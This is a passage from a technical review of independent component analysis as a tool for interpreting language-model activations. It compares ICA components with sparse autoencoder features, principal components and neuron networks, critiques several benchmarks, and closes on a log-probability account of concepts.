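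The SAE result supports the idea behind ICA Lens. SAE training doesn't maximize kurtosis, yet its decoder directions have much heavier tails than random ones, even with the interference. Heavy tails therefore seem common among SAE directions, but the direction with the heaviest tail isn't necessarily the most useful. Tests of prediction and intervention measure usefulness more directly.

### How much context a component needs

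A component can have heavy tails because it responds to one particular word or because it tracks a topic over a whole passage. To tell these apart, Liu and Han introduced the effective receptive field, which estimates how many tokens of text are needed to bring about a component's response:

1. Find the token where the component has its largest absolute score, and note the sign.
2. Collect all tokens whose scores have the same sign and are more than half as large. There are usually about 20.
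3. For each of them, run the model on that token alone, then on it and the token before it, and so on up to 11 tokens.
4. Record the shortest text for which the component is again among the 15 strongest at that token, with the same sign. If none works, record 11.
5. Average these lengths.

Some examples from the audit:

| Component | Effective receptive field | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| The word "after" (GPT-2, layer 0) | 1.0 | 298 |
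| Video-game talk (GPT-2, layer 10) | 3.2 | 31 |
| Reference to a spokesperson (GPT-2, layer 9) | 5.3 | 24 |
| Reference to one of two recent alternatives (Gemma, layer 13) | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Memorized string in code (Qwen, layer 23) | 11+ | 184 |

The mix of components changes gradually with depth. Early layers contain mostly components that depend only on the token itself, along with a few that depend on context. Later layers have more components that depend on medium or long contexts, but still have many that respond to single tokens. The components with the largest receptive fields are often most common in the middle layers.

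Components with heavier tails tend to need less context. The rank correlation between excess kurtosis and receptive field is between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models, so there are many exceptions, such as the memorized string. Liu and Han suggest that this could explain why Cunningham and colleagues found slightly higher interpretability scores for SAE features with heavier tails. If a component responds to one word, its top examples all contain that word, which makes the pattern easier to spot than when a component depends on something eight tokens earlier.

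Part of the correlation may come from how the receptive field is defined. A component with very heavy tails has very large top scores, so it can lose most of its score when the context is cut and still rank among the 15 strongest. A component with modest top scores drops out sooner, even if it loses the same share.

The fixed cutoff of 15 also complicates comparisons between layers. It covers 2.6% of the components in a layer with 576 but 0.65% in a layer with 2,304, so receptive fields may look shorter in layers where Liu and Han had to reduce the number of components. *Future projects* calls the measure a useful heuristic and suggests comparing different criteria for recovery.

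### Can people name the components?

Liu and Han drew 50 components at random from each model and had expert annotators label them. An annotator looked at the component's top examples and, if the pattern was unclear, at examples with middling, near-zero and opposite scores. The annotator then proposed a label and wrote test sentences, some that should activate the component and similar ones that should not, and revised the label until it fit the results.

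The layer 0 component for "after", for example, scores −22.4 in a sentence about going out to play after finishing homework, and −1.0 when "when" replaces "after". In a harder test, the gaming component in layer 10 scores 21.5 in advice about not fighting "before dragon" in a video game, but only 0.2 in a sentence with the same structure about not leaving before dinner.

| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
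|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Annotators gave 127 of the 150 components (85%) a high-confidence label. They labeled only the side of each component with the largest absolute score, which avoids the meaningless ends that lowered scores in Musil and Mareček's word intruder test.

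A second expert then checked the 127 labels with new test sentences, scored each from 0 to 10, and found 121 labels supported and the other 6 partly supported. But the expert saw each label before writing its test sentences, and the check apparently included no deliberately wrong labels, so it doesn't show how often a plausible but wrong label would pass.

Some of the supported labels also changed considerably. One GPT-2 component's label changed from "Scientific research, Citation" to the period at the end of a title in a list of scientific references. Both labels fit the top examples, but the first describes a topic and the second a punctuation mark. The 121 supported labels are therefore good evidence that the components respond to recognizable patterns, but weaker evidence that the initial labels described those patterns correctly.

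The sample included only converged components, so it left out the unstable ones in layers that passed by the 95% rule and every direction that Liu and Han dropped when they halved the number of components. If most of Gemma's layers have only 576 components, the finding that 86% of Gemma components have high-confidence labels doesn't cover the rest of those layers' 2,304 dimensions.

The bigger gap is that Liu and Han didn't run the same audit on SAE features or random directions, so the 85% can't show that ICA components are easier to name than either. *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* did include random directions in its comparison, and the high scores Korznikov and colleagues found for partly random SAEs show why such controls matter.

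The audit has a rough substitute for random directions, because a few of the sampled components are nearly Gaussian. Ten of the 150 have an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less. Annotators marked six of these as unclear, gave three a low-confidence label, and gave one a high-confidence label. Of the other 140 components, 126 (90%) got a high-confidence label. The contrast suggests that the annotators weren't simply reading meaning into any list of examples. But ten components is a small sample, and the viewer displayed each component's kurtosis, so the annotators could have known which ones to doubt.

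A second useful control would be a transformer with random weights, like those in which Heap and colleagues found readable single-token features. Of the 143 components given a type in Liu and Han's audit, 54 respond to particular words and 11 to spelling, such as words with the letter Z. Components like these might also appear in an untrained GPT-2, but the 33 for short phrases, 20 for sentence-level patterns, and 25 for broader topics, position or distant context would probably be harder to find there.

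### One word in four places

To show how components combine, Liu and Han wrote a short paragraph that uses "bank" four times and listed the five strongest components at each occurrence in GPT-2. In the text, a woman deposits a check at the bank and later sits on a grassy bank by a river. The last sentence contrasts a bank that has accounts and vaults with a bank of earth.

In the token embeddings, all four occurrences of "bank" have the same components, including ones for banks and mortgages, for rooms or places, and for the letter B. The components then diverge over the following layers. For the grassy bank, components for water, sitting and body movement become strong in later layers, but no single component stands for the riverside meaning. Components for the other occurrences include finance, investment and departments.

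The fourth "bank" refers to a bank of earth, but finance components are still among its strongest. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations at "bank" can reflect the preceding text about accounts and vaults but not the later words "of earth".

Liu and Han take the first "bank" as a sign that the model can begin to settle the word's meaning from the preceding words, since "deposit a check" comes only later. But the preceding words are just "Maya stopped at the", and the embedding already had a strong component for banks and mortgages. The finance components could therefore reflect the word's usual meaning more than its context. The grassy bank is better evidence that context matters, because its components move away from the usual meaning.

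Following one component through a sentence can show that its label is too narrow. A finance component in layer 6 rises at "bank" and stays active near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", so it responds to more than the word "bank". It stays close to zero in a sentence about studying at a library.

ICA breaks down Qwen's static embeddings much as it broke down the embedding of "ferrari" in the work of Yamagiwa and colleagues. "King" and "queen" share a component for royalty. "Queen" also has one for women and one for the letter Q, and "king" has one for the letter K. The component for women is among the five strongest for "actress", but "actor" has no matching component for men. A single difference vector between "actor" and "actress" would not show this asymmetry.

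These examples are hand-picked, and many of the listed components are labeled only with a question mark, especially in Gemma. Five components may also leave out most of a vector. The later releases report each component's share of a token's total squared score, so adding up the five shares would show how much of "bank" the listed components account for.

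## ICA components compared with sparse autoencoder features and principal components

A component that an annotator can name may still be of little practical use. Liu and Han compared the usefulness of ICA components and SAE features on two of the eight tests in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). The first test predicts a label from a few features, and the second deletes features and measures which predictions get worse. ICA did about as well as much larger public SAEs on the first test. It did better than them on the second when few features were deleted, but that test has serious known flaws.

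### Predicting a label from a few features

The prediction test, sparse probing, measures how concentrated a concept is. In AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, one task is to tell world news from everything else:

1. Run the language model on each article and compute the value of every feature at every token.
2. Average each feature over the article.
3. On the training articles, find the k features whose averages best separate world news from the rest.
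4. Train a linear classifier on these k numbers alone, and measure its accuracy on new articles.

A classifier that uses one feature (k = 1) is enough if a single feature tracks world news, but a classifier that uses only a few will do badly if the information is spread over hundreds of features.

SAE features are never negative, but ICA scores can have either sign. Liu and Han therefore split each component's score s into two features, max(s, 0) and max(−s, 0), so a score of −3 becomes 0 on the first and 3 on the second. The classifier can then use the meaningful end of a component and ignore the other. Splitting also keeps information that averaging would lose. If a component's score is 4 at one token and −4 at another, its average is 0, but each new feature averages 2. Liu and Han split principal components the same way.

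ICA was compared mainly with public SAEs, such as Google's Gemma Scope. For one Gemma layer, the comparison also included Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones so that the first features can serve as a small SAE by themselves. The other alternatives were PCA and ITDA, which needs little training.

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, build a dictionary from a model's activations. They try to reconstruct each new activation from a few dictionary entries, and if the error is too large, they add the activation to the dictionary. Building the dictionary takes about 1% of the time needed to train an SAE, and every entry is labeled with the text and token that produced it. When they replaced a model's activations with the reconstructions, ITDA did about as well as SAEs or slightly worse on Pythia models, but substantially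 worse on Gemma 2.

Liu and Han averaged accuracy over eight datasets and two layers per model, and published the results as curves without exact values. In GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen, ICA was close to the public SAEs and consistently above PCA and ITDA. In layer 12 of Gemma, it was also more accurate than the smaller Matryoshka SAEs, so a small dictionary alone does not explain ICA's good results.

ICA had far fewer features to choose from. GPT-2's 768 dimensions allow at most 1,536 half-components, while its public SAE has more than 29,000 features. With more features, it is more likely that one matches a label by chance, as Korznikov and colleagues argued about their partly random SAEs. But a large dictionary can also split a concept across several narrow features, which is a disadvantage when k is small. It's hard to say which effect is stronger here.

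ICA's lead over PCA agrees with the results for static embeddings, where ten ICA coordinates preserved much more than ten principal components. However, the test may have put PCA at a disadvantage. If step 3 compares raw averages, it favors components with large variance. Suppose the averages for world news and other news differ by 2 on a component with a standard deviation of 10, and by 1 on a component with a standard deviation of 1. The first would rank higher, although the second separates the articles much better. ICA avoids this problem because its components all have the same variance. Liu and Han don't mention rescaling the principal components.

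Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component accounts for 97% of the variance in the middle layer of GPT-2 and 78% in that of Gemma 2 2B. Massive activations cause this large share, so the component carries little information about an article's topic. Whitened principal components would be a better baseline, because they would differ from ICA components only by a rotation. Delisle and Tan also cite a study by Saraswatula and Klindt in which whitening the activations improved the sparse probing scores of two SAE designs. Some of ICA's success could therefore come from whitening.

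Matching SAEs at classification does not make ICA a good choice for the task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers built on SAE features did worse than ordinary logistic regression, including when training data were scarce, when labels were noisy and when the test data differed from the training data.

Researchers also disagree on whether the task reveals much about SAEs. In an exchange about similar experiments, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE, one that completely broke activations down into understandable features, might not make classifiers generalize much better. By the same reasoning, ICA's scores show that some concepts are concentrated in a few components, but not that the other components are correct.

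### Deleting features

The second test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), checks whether deleting features removes one concept without affecting others. With news topics, for example, it first trains a separate classifier for each topic on the model's activations. It then finds the N features most closely associated with world news, sets them to zero, rebuilds the activations and measures the accuracy of all the classifiers again. The score is the drop in accuracy for world news minus the average drop for the other topics.

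Suppose all the classifiers start at 95% accuracy. If deleting ten features lowers the world news classifier to 70% and the others to 93%, the score is 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23. If it lowers all of them to 70%, the score is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

Liu and Han again used the half-components, then recombined them and applied the writing map to convert the result back to activations. An SAE feature at zero is off, as it is on most tokens, whereas an ICA component at zero is at its average. Deleting a component's positive half therefore sets its positive scores to the average and leaves its other scores unchanged.

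With small and medium N, ICA scored higher than the public SAEs in all three models. Deleting a few ICA components did a lot of damage to the intended classifier and little to the others. With larger N, ICA's side effects grew, and the SAEs caught up with it and in some cases overtook it.

The reversal probably occurs because the ICA dictionary is much smaller than the SAE's, so deleting the same number of entries removes a larger share of it and is bound to affect other topics. At N = 500, the largest number tested, the deletions cover at least a third of GPT-2's half-components but less than 2% of the SAE's features. The contrast may be sharper in Gemma. If the two tested layers had only 576 components, as the numbering in Liu and Han's audit suggests, 500 deletions cover 43% of the half-components, compared with 3% of an SAE with 16,384 features.

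Dictionary size could also explain ICA's lead at small N. If an SAE has separate features for elections, wars and treaties, deleting one leaves the classifier with the others. A single broad ICA component might cover all three. The test would then favor broad features, whether or not they are correct.

Liu and Han ran this test only on ICA and the public SAEs, so it doesn't show whether ICA beats PCA or ITDA at selective deletion. They also left out Matryoshka SAEs, which, according to Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page, did best on TPP among the seven SAE designs tested there, at the usual levels of sparsity.

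### How reliable the two tests are

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the tests now in the suite. Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds, so any variation in a test's score was noise. The last column below gives the smallest score difference between two single runs that is significant at the 5% level.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
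|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Larger version of sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.039 |

Sparse probing is fairly steady, but TPP is very noisy when N is small. At N = 50, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. ICA looked best in this small-N range. But its lead appeared in three models, and Liu and Han averaged over layers and datasets, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

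To test whether steady scores also measure the right thing, Chanin made artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions, trained 35 SAEs on them, and checked whether SAEs that matched the true directions better also scored higher. For sparse probing, they usually did. When the concepts involved features the SAEs could be expected to learn, the rank correlation was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on k and the type of concept. For TPP, the correlation was −0.03 with N = 10. With N = 500 it rose to 0.60, but it was even higher (0.71) for features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn, where a good test should show no correlation.

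When N was 50 or more, the TPP score of every real SAE also fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends not using the test. Liu and Han cite this audit and warn against relying on TPP by itself. Their result shows that ICA components can change a classifier's predictions selectively, but it's a poor reason to prefer ICA components to SAE features.

The sparse probing result is better supported, but two methods with the same probing accuracy can still differ a good deal in quality. On Chanin's artificial data, nearly every SAE got above 99% accuracy at recognizing a single feature with k = 16, although their average cosine with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The larger version of sparse probing, which has 113 datasets and tunes its classifiers more carefully, was the most reliable test in the audit. Evaluating ICA with this version would be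 a simple way to check Liu and Han's claim.

### Do ICA and SAEs find the same directions?

If ICA and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) both recover directions that the language model uses, they should often agree. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the public SAE decoder direction in the same layer with the highest absolute cosine similarity to the component's writing direction. They also checked whether that SAE feature was active at the token where the component was strongest, and how it ranked among the active features.

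From the components in their human audit, they picked the ones with the lowest, median and highest cosine in each model:

| Model | Component | Cosine with nearest SAE feature | Rank of that feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | "Water", "removed" | 0.10 | inactive |
| GPT-2 | "After" | 0.44 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | Conditional repetition | 0.75 | 14 |
| Gemma | "71" in a contract number | 0.09 | inactive |
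| Gemma | Accusations of bad behavior | 0.43 | 33 |
| Gemma | Stories centered on women | 0.73 | 3 |
| Qwen | A certain name | 0.08 | inactive |
| Qwen | Study protocols | 0.42 | 1 |
| Qwen | Either/or constructions | 0.68 | 3 |

The medians are between 0.42 and 0.44, well above chance. The nearest of 16,384 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with a component. In GPT-2, which has fewer dimensions and more SAE features, it would be about 0.15. Real directions aren't spread evenly over the space, so the true chance level is probably somewhat higher, but the typical component clearly has a related SAE feature.

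The nearest SAE feature is only loosely similar, though. A component could have a cosine of this size with it by combining several narrower SAE features. For example, an equal blend of five orthogonal decoder directions would have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each. Looking only for the nearest feature would miss this relationship. Rebuilding each component from a handful of SAE features would show how common it is.

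Liu and Han conclude that ICA also finds components that no single SAE feature captures well. The three cases with the lowest cosines support this only weakly. The "71" and name components have excess kurtosis of only 0.5 and 1.0, and the annotators had little confidence in either label. Such nearly Gaussian components may be arbitrary directions, in which case the SAE's lack of matching features isn't a flaw.

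The water component is more interesting because its label was well supported and its kurtosis (6.7) is higher. But its inactive neighbor still shows only that the SAE feature with the most similar direction doesn't respond to "water". Another feature with a different decoder direction might respond to the word. Comparing when features are active, instead of comparing their directions, would settle this.

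SAEs also don't fully agree with one another. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points, and counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with some feature in another run was at least 0.7. Roughly half to two thirds of features were shared, depending on the language model. Paulo and Belrose had earlier found that only about 30% were shared for a Llama model. None of the sampled ICA components from Qwen has a counterpart in the public SAE at the 0.7 threshold, so ICA and SAEs agree less than two SAEs do.

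Massive activations make some SAE features especially unstable. In GPT-2, the SAE has to reproduce the huge first principal component. Many different combinations of features can do this, and the SAE learns a different one in each run. Delisle and Tan ranked the features by how much deleting each one harmed the model's predictions, and found that about 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run. Among 50 features chosen at random, about half as many would have had no counterpart. Gemma 2 2B, where the first component is less dominant, showed the opposite pattern, with 87% of the top 50 shared between runs.

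These unstable features make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so they can't explain why the typical cosine between ICA and SAEs is moderate. But they do show that an SAE feature can't be assumed correct when checking an ICA component against it. When Delisle and Tan removed the first principal component before training, 73% to 99.5% of the top features were shared in the affected models. ICA Lens reduces the same problem by scaling and whitening the activations.

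Where the two methods agree, each can help check the other's labels. The Gemma component for stories centered on women is close to an SAE feature labeled as positive affirmations and encouragement on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features. Liu and Han tested this feature on three sentences. Its value was 99.5 for a woman passionate about books, travel, beauty and cheese, 77 for a man with the same interests, and 40.75 for a man passionate about cars, football and video games. All three sentences are equally positive, so the public label is at best incomplete. Changing the interests lowered the value more than changing the person's sex, so the feature seems to respond to stereotypically feminine topics as well as to women.

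### Spans of words and single tokens

The two methods also seem to respond to text differently. Liu and Han went back to the sentence in which Maya stops at the bank. They selected the strongest ICA component and the strongest SAE feature at each token, then plotted each one over the whole sentence. Most of the SAE features peaked at one token or over a very short stretch. Several ICA components changed more gradually, including a financial one that stayed active across the related words.

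We would expect this if ICA has to cover the same text with fewer, broader components. But part of the contrast comes from the SAE's threshold, which can turn a gentle slope into an isolated peak. Liu and Han also divided each curve by its own maximum, which makes the background of a weak component look larger. Plotting the SAE's values before the threshold would show how much of the difference remains.

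Many of the ICA components in the human audit respond to a single word, so long spans aren't typical. A component for "if", for example, produces peaks as narrow as any SAE feature's. The sentence about the bank has several financial words in a row, which makes it a favorable example for a broad financial component. A count over many sentences would be more convincing.

### Cost and dictionary size

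Liu and Han's main argument for ICA is that it needs little data and computation. Gemma Scope, which they use for comparison, consists of hundreds of SAEs with tens of millions of features in all. Google trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project stored about 20 pebibytes (more than 22 million gigabytes) of activations and used over a fifth of the computing power it took to train GPT-3. ICA Lens used one million activations per layer, while a single Gemma Scope SAE used 4,000 to 16,000 times as many.

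ICA also takes much less computation than training an SAE. Each FastICA iteration requires about two multiplications of the data by a square matrix, so 50 iterations on a million activations with 2,304 dimensions take about 10¹⁵ operations. An SAE with 16,384 features has about 75 million weights. At six operations per weight per token, training it on 4 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, almost 2,000 times as many. Both figures leave out the computation needed to collect the activations from the language model, where ICA has a similar advantage because it uses a smaller sample.

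However, dictionaries can be trained on much less data than Gemma Scope used. Delisle and Tan trained their SAEs on 5 million tokens, with four features for every dimension, and Leask and colleagues built ITDA dictionaries from about a million. Gemma Scope's SAEs are also free to download, so a researcher who studies Gemma 2 saves little compute by using ICA. ICA has yet to be compared with an SAE trained on the same million activations.

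ICA takes little compute, but it is limited to one component per dimension. That means 2,304 components for a layer of Gemma 2 2B, while the largest Gemma Scope dictionaries for this model have about a million features. Leask and colleagues point out that those SAEs have almost 5 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the language model. If a layer represents tens of thousands of distinct features, most of them can't have their own ICA component. Some will share a component with related features, and others will be spread thinly over many components.

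*Future projects* suggests two ways around the limit. The first is to fit ICA separately on different kinds of text, since legal documents and computer code might bring out different directions in the same layer. Liu has released two fits for Qwen 3.5 2B, one on the Pile sample and one on a chat dataset, which would allow a first test of this idea. The second is overcomplete ICA, a family of methods that look for more sources than there are dimensions. The page also proposes combining ICA with SAEs and using ICA components to steer what a model writes. Steering is harder than changing a classifier's output and would show more directly whether the model uses the components.

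ICA's low compute requirement is most useful for models and data that no public SAE covers. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (Kitano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) applied ICA to three models that accept both images and text: Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. These models turn an image into a few hundred tokens and process them in the same layers as words. Kitano and colleagues gave each model 740 photographs, ten for each of 74 kinds of object, and split each layer's activations into 740 components.

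Some components in the Qwen model responded to zebras or broccoli, some to dark regions, and others to a position, such as the upper left of the image. To count them, Kitano and colleagues looked at the 100 tokens with the highest scores on each component. They called a component object-selective if most of these tokens fell on the same kind of object, and position-selective if they came from nearly the same place. Object-selective components were common in early layers of all three models, while position-selective ones became much more common in the later layers of Qwen.

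The count of object components may be too high. Each photograph produces at least about 250 tokens, so a component's top 100 tokens could all come from one picture of a zebra. There are also as many components as photographs, so some components could each represent a single image. Requiring the top tokens to come from several photographs would rule this out. Kitano and colleagues also did not compare their components with SAE features, so their study extends ICA to a new kind of data but does not test Liu and Han's benchmark results.

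## Three further uses: neuron networks, sentence embeddings and concept probabilities

Most of the studies so far use ICA to find readable axes for words, tokens or pieces of images. ICA can also group a model's neurons, or show how an embedding model separates two kinds of text. A recent alternative to sparse autoencoders keeps ICA's linear mixing but drops the assumption of independent sources.

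### Neurons that are active together

In brain scans, ICA finds sets of regions that are active together, known as functional networks. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar networks in GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ChatGLM3-6B-base. It treated each neuron as a point in a brain scan and each token as a moment in time.

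The "neurons" here are the output coordinates that each MLP adds to the residual stream, not the hidden neurons inside the MLP. GPT-2 has 12 layers with 768 such outputs each, or 9,216 in all.

The data form a table with one row per token and one column per neuron. ICA can treat each token as a data point, as ICA Lens does, and make the components' scores as independent as possible across tokens. It can instead treat each neuron as a data point and make the components' weights as independent as possible across neurons. This second approach, called spatial ICA, is the usual one for brain scans.

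The choice matters when two networks of neurons respond to the same text. For example, one network might respond to legal terms and another to formal style. Legal texts are usually formal, so the activity of the two networks is far from independent across tokens. But if the networks share hardly any neurons, they can still be nearly independent across neurons, and spatial ICA could separate them.

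The 2025 study took its aim from brain imaging, but its equations describe the first approach. It derives each network from the mixing matrix by keeping only the neurons with the largest weights. A network is therefore much like a writing direction in ICA Lens with the small entries removed. In a follow-up, *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), the same group switched to a spatial method, CanICA, and explained the difference.

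To see whether networks recur, Liu and colleagues extracted ten template networks from 100 texts, then ten networks from each of 100 other texts. They counted two networks as a match if the neurons they shared made up more than 20% of the neurons in either. In GPT-2, one template had 208 matches in encyclopedia articles, or more than two per article, so networks from the same article must overlap a good deal. In ChatGLM, the largest model, all ten templates together had only 19 matches across four kinds of text. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few, but they did not test this.

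### Masking networks and keeping them alone

Next they set the neurons in ten networks to zero and measured how well the model still worked. For GPT-2, which they had fine-tuned for each task, they compared this with masking a random 15% of all neurons, although the ten networks contain less than 2% of them.

| Task | Unmodified | Random 15% masked | Ten networks masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
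| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Answering questions (SQuAD) | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

A few neurons can account for most of the accuracy lost to masking. Masking one network of 15 neurons lowered accuracy on AG News from 0.86 to 0.68, while masking another of the same size hardly changed it. The accuracy of Qwen and ChatGLM, which had to write out their answers, fell to zero or nearly zero on most tasks. Guessing would have scored higher than zero, so the models had evidently stopped producing usable answers. When ChatGLM had to summarize a news story with one network masked at a time, it sometimes wrote a readable summary and sometimes strings of numbers. These failures look more like general damage than the loss of a particular skill.

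Random neurons are also a weak control, because the method is likely to select the few residual-stream coordinates with unusually large values that Elhage and colleagues described. Every component has variance one, so a neuron whose output varies ten times as much as another's will tend to have weights about ten times as large, and will pass the threshold more easily. Liu and colleagues don't mention rescaling the neurons in this study. Most of the neurons they selected are in the deeper layers, where MLP outputs tend to be larger, which fits this explanation. A better control would mask the same number of neurons, choosing the most variable ones without using ICA.

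Methods other than ICA can also find small sets of important units. *The LLM Language Network* used a procedure from brain imaging to locate language-selective units in 18 models. Removing these units caused severe language deficits, while removing random units did not. The masking result is therefore evidence that some units matter much more than others, but not that ICA is needed to find them.

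The opposite experiment kept only the neurons in the networks and masked the rest. On AG News, GPT-2 scored 0.68 with ten networks (86 neurons) and matched the unmodified model with 512 networks (1,606 neurons). Liu and colleagues conclude that about 10% of the neurons are enough for acceptable performance. But by their counts, GPT-2 matched its original score with under 10% of the neurons on only two of eight tasks. On the other six, it needed 13% to 34% of the neurons to come within 0.001 of that score.

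The scores can also be misleading. On CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, Qwen scored 0.6913 both unmodified and with 64 or more networks kept. This equals the share of acceptable sentences in the validation set, so the model probably answered "acceptable" every time. The experiment also left the attention layers intact and had no comparison with the same number of randomly chosen neurons, so it's unclear how much of the remaining performance depends on which neurons were kept.

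The pruning study is a better test. It analyzed the neurons inside the MLPs, rescaled each one to the same variance, and compared the results with established pruning methods. With 20% of Vicuna-7B removed, the ICA method averaged 54.2% on six tests, compared with 59.2% for the full model and 52.8% for FLAP, which scores neurons by how much they fluctuate. When both methods used FLAP's correction for the removed neurons, ICA averaged 54.3% and FLAP 53.3%. Identifying networks therefore seems to help, but only by about one percentage point.

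The group has also used networks to detect copied models. In *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), they extracted 64 networks from each of two models and correlated the networks' activity over the same texts. Llama 2 7B and its chat version scored 0.95. The score is the highest of 4,096 average correlations, so one well-matched pair of networks is enough to produce a high score.

### A language axis in sentence embeddings

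Researchers at the University of Turku used ICA to study why some embedding models perform better than others. These models turn a whole text into one vector, which is useful for search or for finding translations. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* covers 25 models and five datasets from MTEB, a standard collection of tests. Each dataset contains paired texts, such as English sentences and their French translations.

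If a model represents language along one direction, the two sentences in a translation pair should differ mainly on that axis. The Turku team measured this as follows:

1. Embed both sides of every pair.
2. Run FastICA on all the embeddings together, with only 32 components.
3. For each component, average the absolute difference between the two texts in a pair.
4. Compute the Gini coefficient of the 32 averages.

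The Gini coefficient is 0 if all the averages are equal and close to 1 if one component accounts for all the difference. For example, it is 0.15 if one average is 2 and the other 31 are 0.3. The team chose a small number of components because larger numbers gave no clear peak or did not converge. This was probably because the datasets were small and uniform.

An axis that separates two languages has two clusters of values, unlike the heavy-tailed [cars] and [dishes] axes. If half the texts are at 1 and half at −1, the excess kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible value. FastICA can still find such an axis because it searches for distributions that differ from a normal one, whether their tails are heavier or lighter.

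The team then checked whether models with a higher Gini coefficient also had higher MTEB scores. For comparison, they measured neighbor overlap, which is how closely the ten nearest neighbors of one text match those of its partner. The table shows rank correlations with the MTEB scores, given as ranges for datasets that cover several languages.

| Dataset | Gini coefficient | Neighbor overlap |
|---|---|---|
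| Translations (Tatoeba) | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| Science questions and answers (ARCChallenge) | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Web questions and answers (WebFAQ) | −0.16 to 0.76 | 0.62 to 0.95 |
| Contradictory statements (RTE3) | 0.41 to 0.71 | −0.23 to 0.39 |
| Articles and summaries (SummEval) | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The correlations are strong for translations, but simple neighbor overlap predicts performance better on four of the five datasets. The ICA measure also depends on the number of components. For Persian web questions, its correlation was −0.16 with 32 components and −0.55 with 64. The RTE3 and SummEval results are based on only 90 and 80 pairs. In noise with 160 points and 32 dimensions, an axis pointing at a single point would have an excess kurtosis of about 6, so some of these components could come from individual texts.

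Pairing each English sentence with a random Greek one instead of its translation reduced the correlation from 0.90 to 0.22. The team concludes that ICA captures a signal that depends on the correct pairing.

This signal probably comes more from the other components than from the language axis. If every English sentence scores higher than every Greek one on an axis, the average absolute difference equals the difference between the two languages' means, so shuffling the pairs can't change it. But random pairs differ more in meaning, so their differences on the other components are larger. In the example with a Gini coefficient of 0.15, increasing those differences from 0.3 to 1.13, the value for unrelated normally distributed scores, would lower the coefficient to 0.02.

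A high Gini coefficient can therefore mean that translations are close together on everything except language. The MTEB task is to match sentences with their translations, so a strong correlation is partly to be expected. The 25 models also include several trained only on English, which tend to do poorly at this task. Repeating the analysis with only the multilingual models would show whether the measure can distinguish between good ones.

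To check stability, the team ran ICA from eight starting points for each combination of four multilingual models (LaBSE, multilingual-e5-large, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and bge-m3) and ten language pairs from Tatoeba. The standard deviation of the Gini coefficient was below 1% of its mean in nearly every case. The component with the largest difference between languages was consistent across runs for all ten language pairs with LaBSE and multilingual-e5-large, for nine with Qwen and for seven with bge-m3. For Ukrainian, six of the eight bge-m3 runs agreed on this component, while the other two agreed only with each other.

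The Turku team focused on the most prominent of 32 components and chose data where they expected a clear peak. The check therefore supports that component's stability but provides little evidence about the other 31, even though the result looks much better than the Icasso results for word vectors, where most components were unstable.

### Activations as mixtures of log-probabilities

ICA assumes that activations are linear mixtures of sources, but it doesn't explain what the sources are or why they should mix linearly. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of Adelaide, argue in *Concept Component Analysis* that the sources are the logarithms of concept probabilities. (They are not the group that studied neuron networks, despite the similar names.) They call their method ConCA.

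A concept here is a hidden variable with a few possible values, such as tense or sentiment. Logarithms are useful for combining the probabilities of concepts because they turn products into sums, which a linear map can compute. If a text is in the past tense with probability 0.9 and negative with probability 0.8, and these are independent given the text, both are true with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The logarithm of 0.72 is the sum of the logarithms of 0.9 and 0.8.

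The argument starts from the way a language model predicts the next token y from a text x. It computes the inner product of its last activation f(x) with an output vector g(y) for each token, then converts these scores to probabilities. For any two tokens,

log p(y₁|x) − log p(y₀|x) = (g(y₁) − g(y₀))ᵀf(x).

Liu and colleagues rewrite the left side using the joint probability of all the concepts, z:

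Σ [p(z|y₁) − p(z|y₀)] log p(z|x) + a constant + a leftover term,

where the sum runs over all combinations of concept values. With enough different tokens, these equations determine f(x). If the text leaves almost no doubt about the concepts, the joint probability is also close to the product of the individual ones. The activation is then approximately a linear mixture of the individual log-probabilities, plus a constant.

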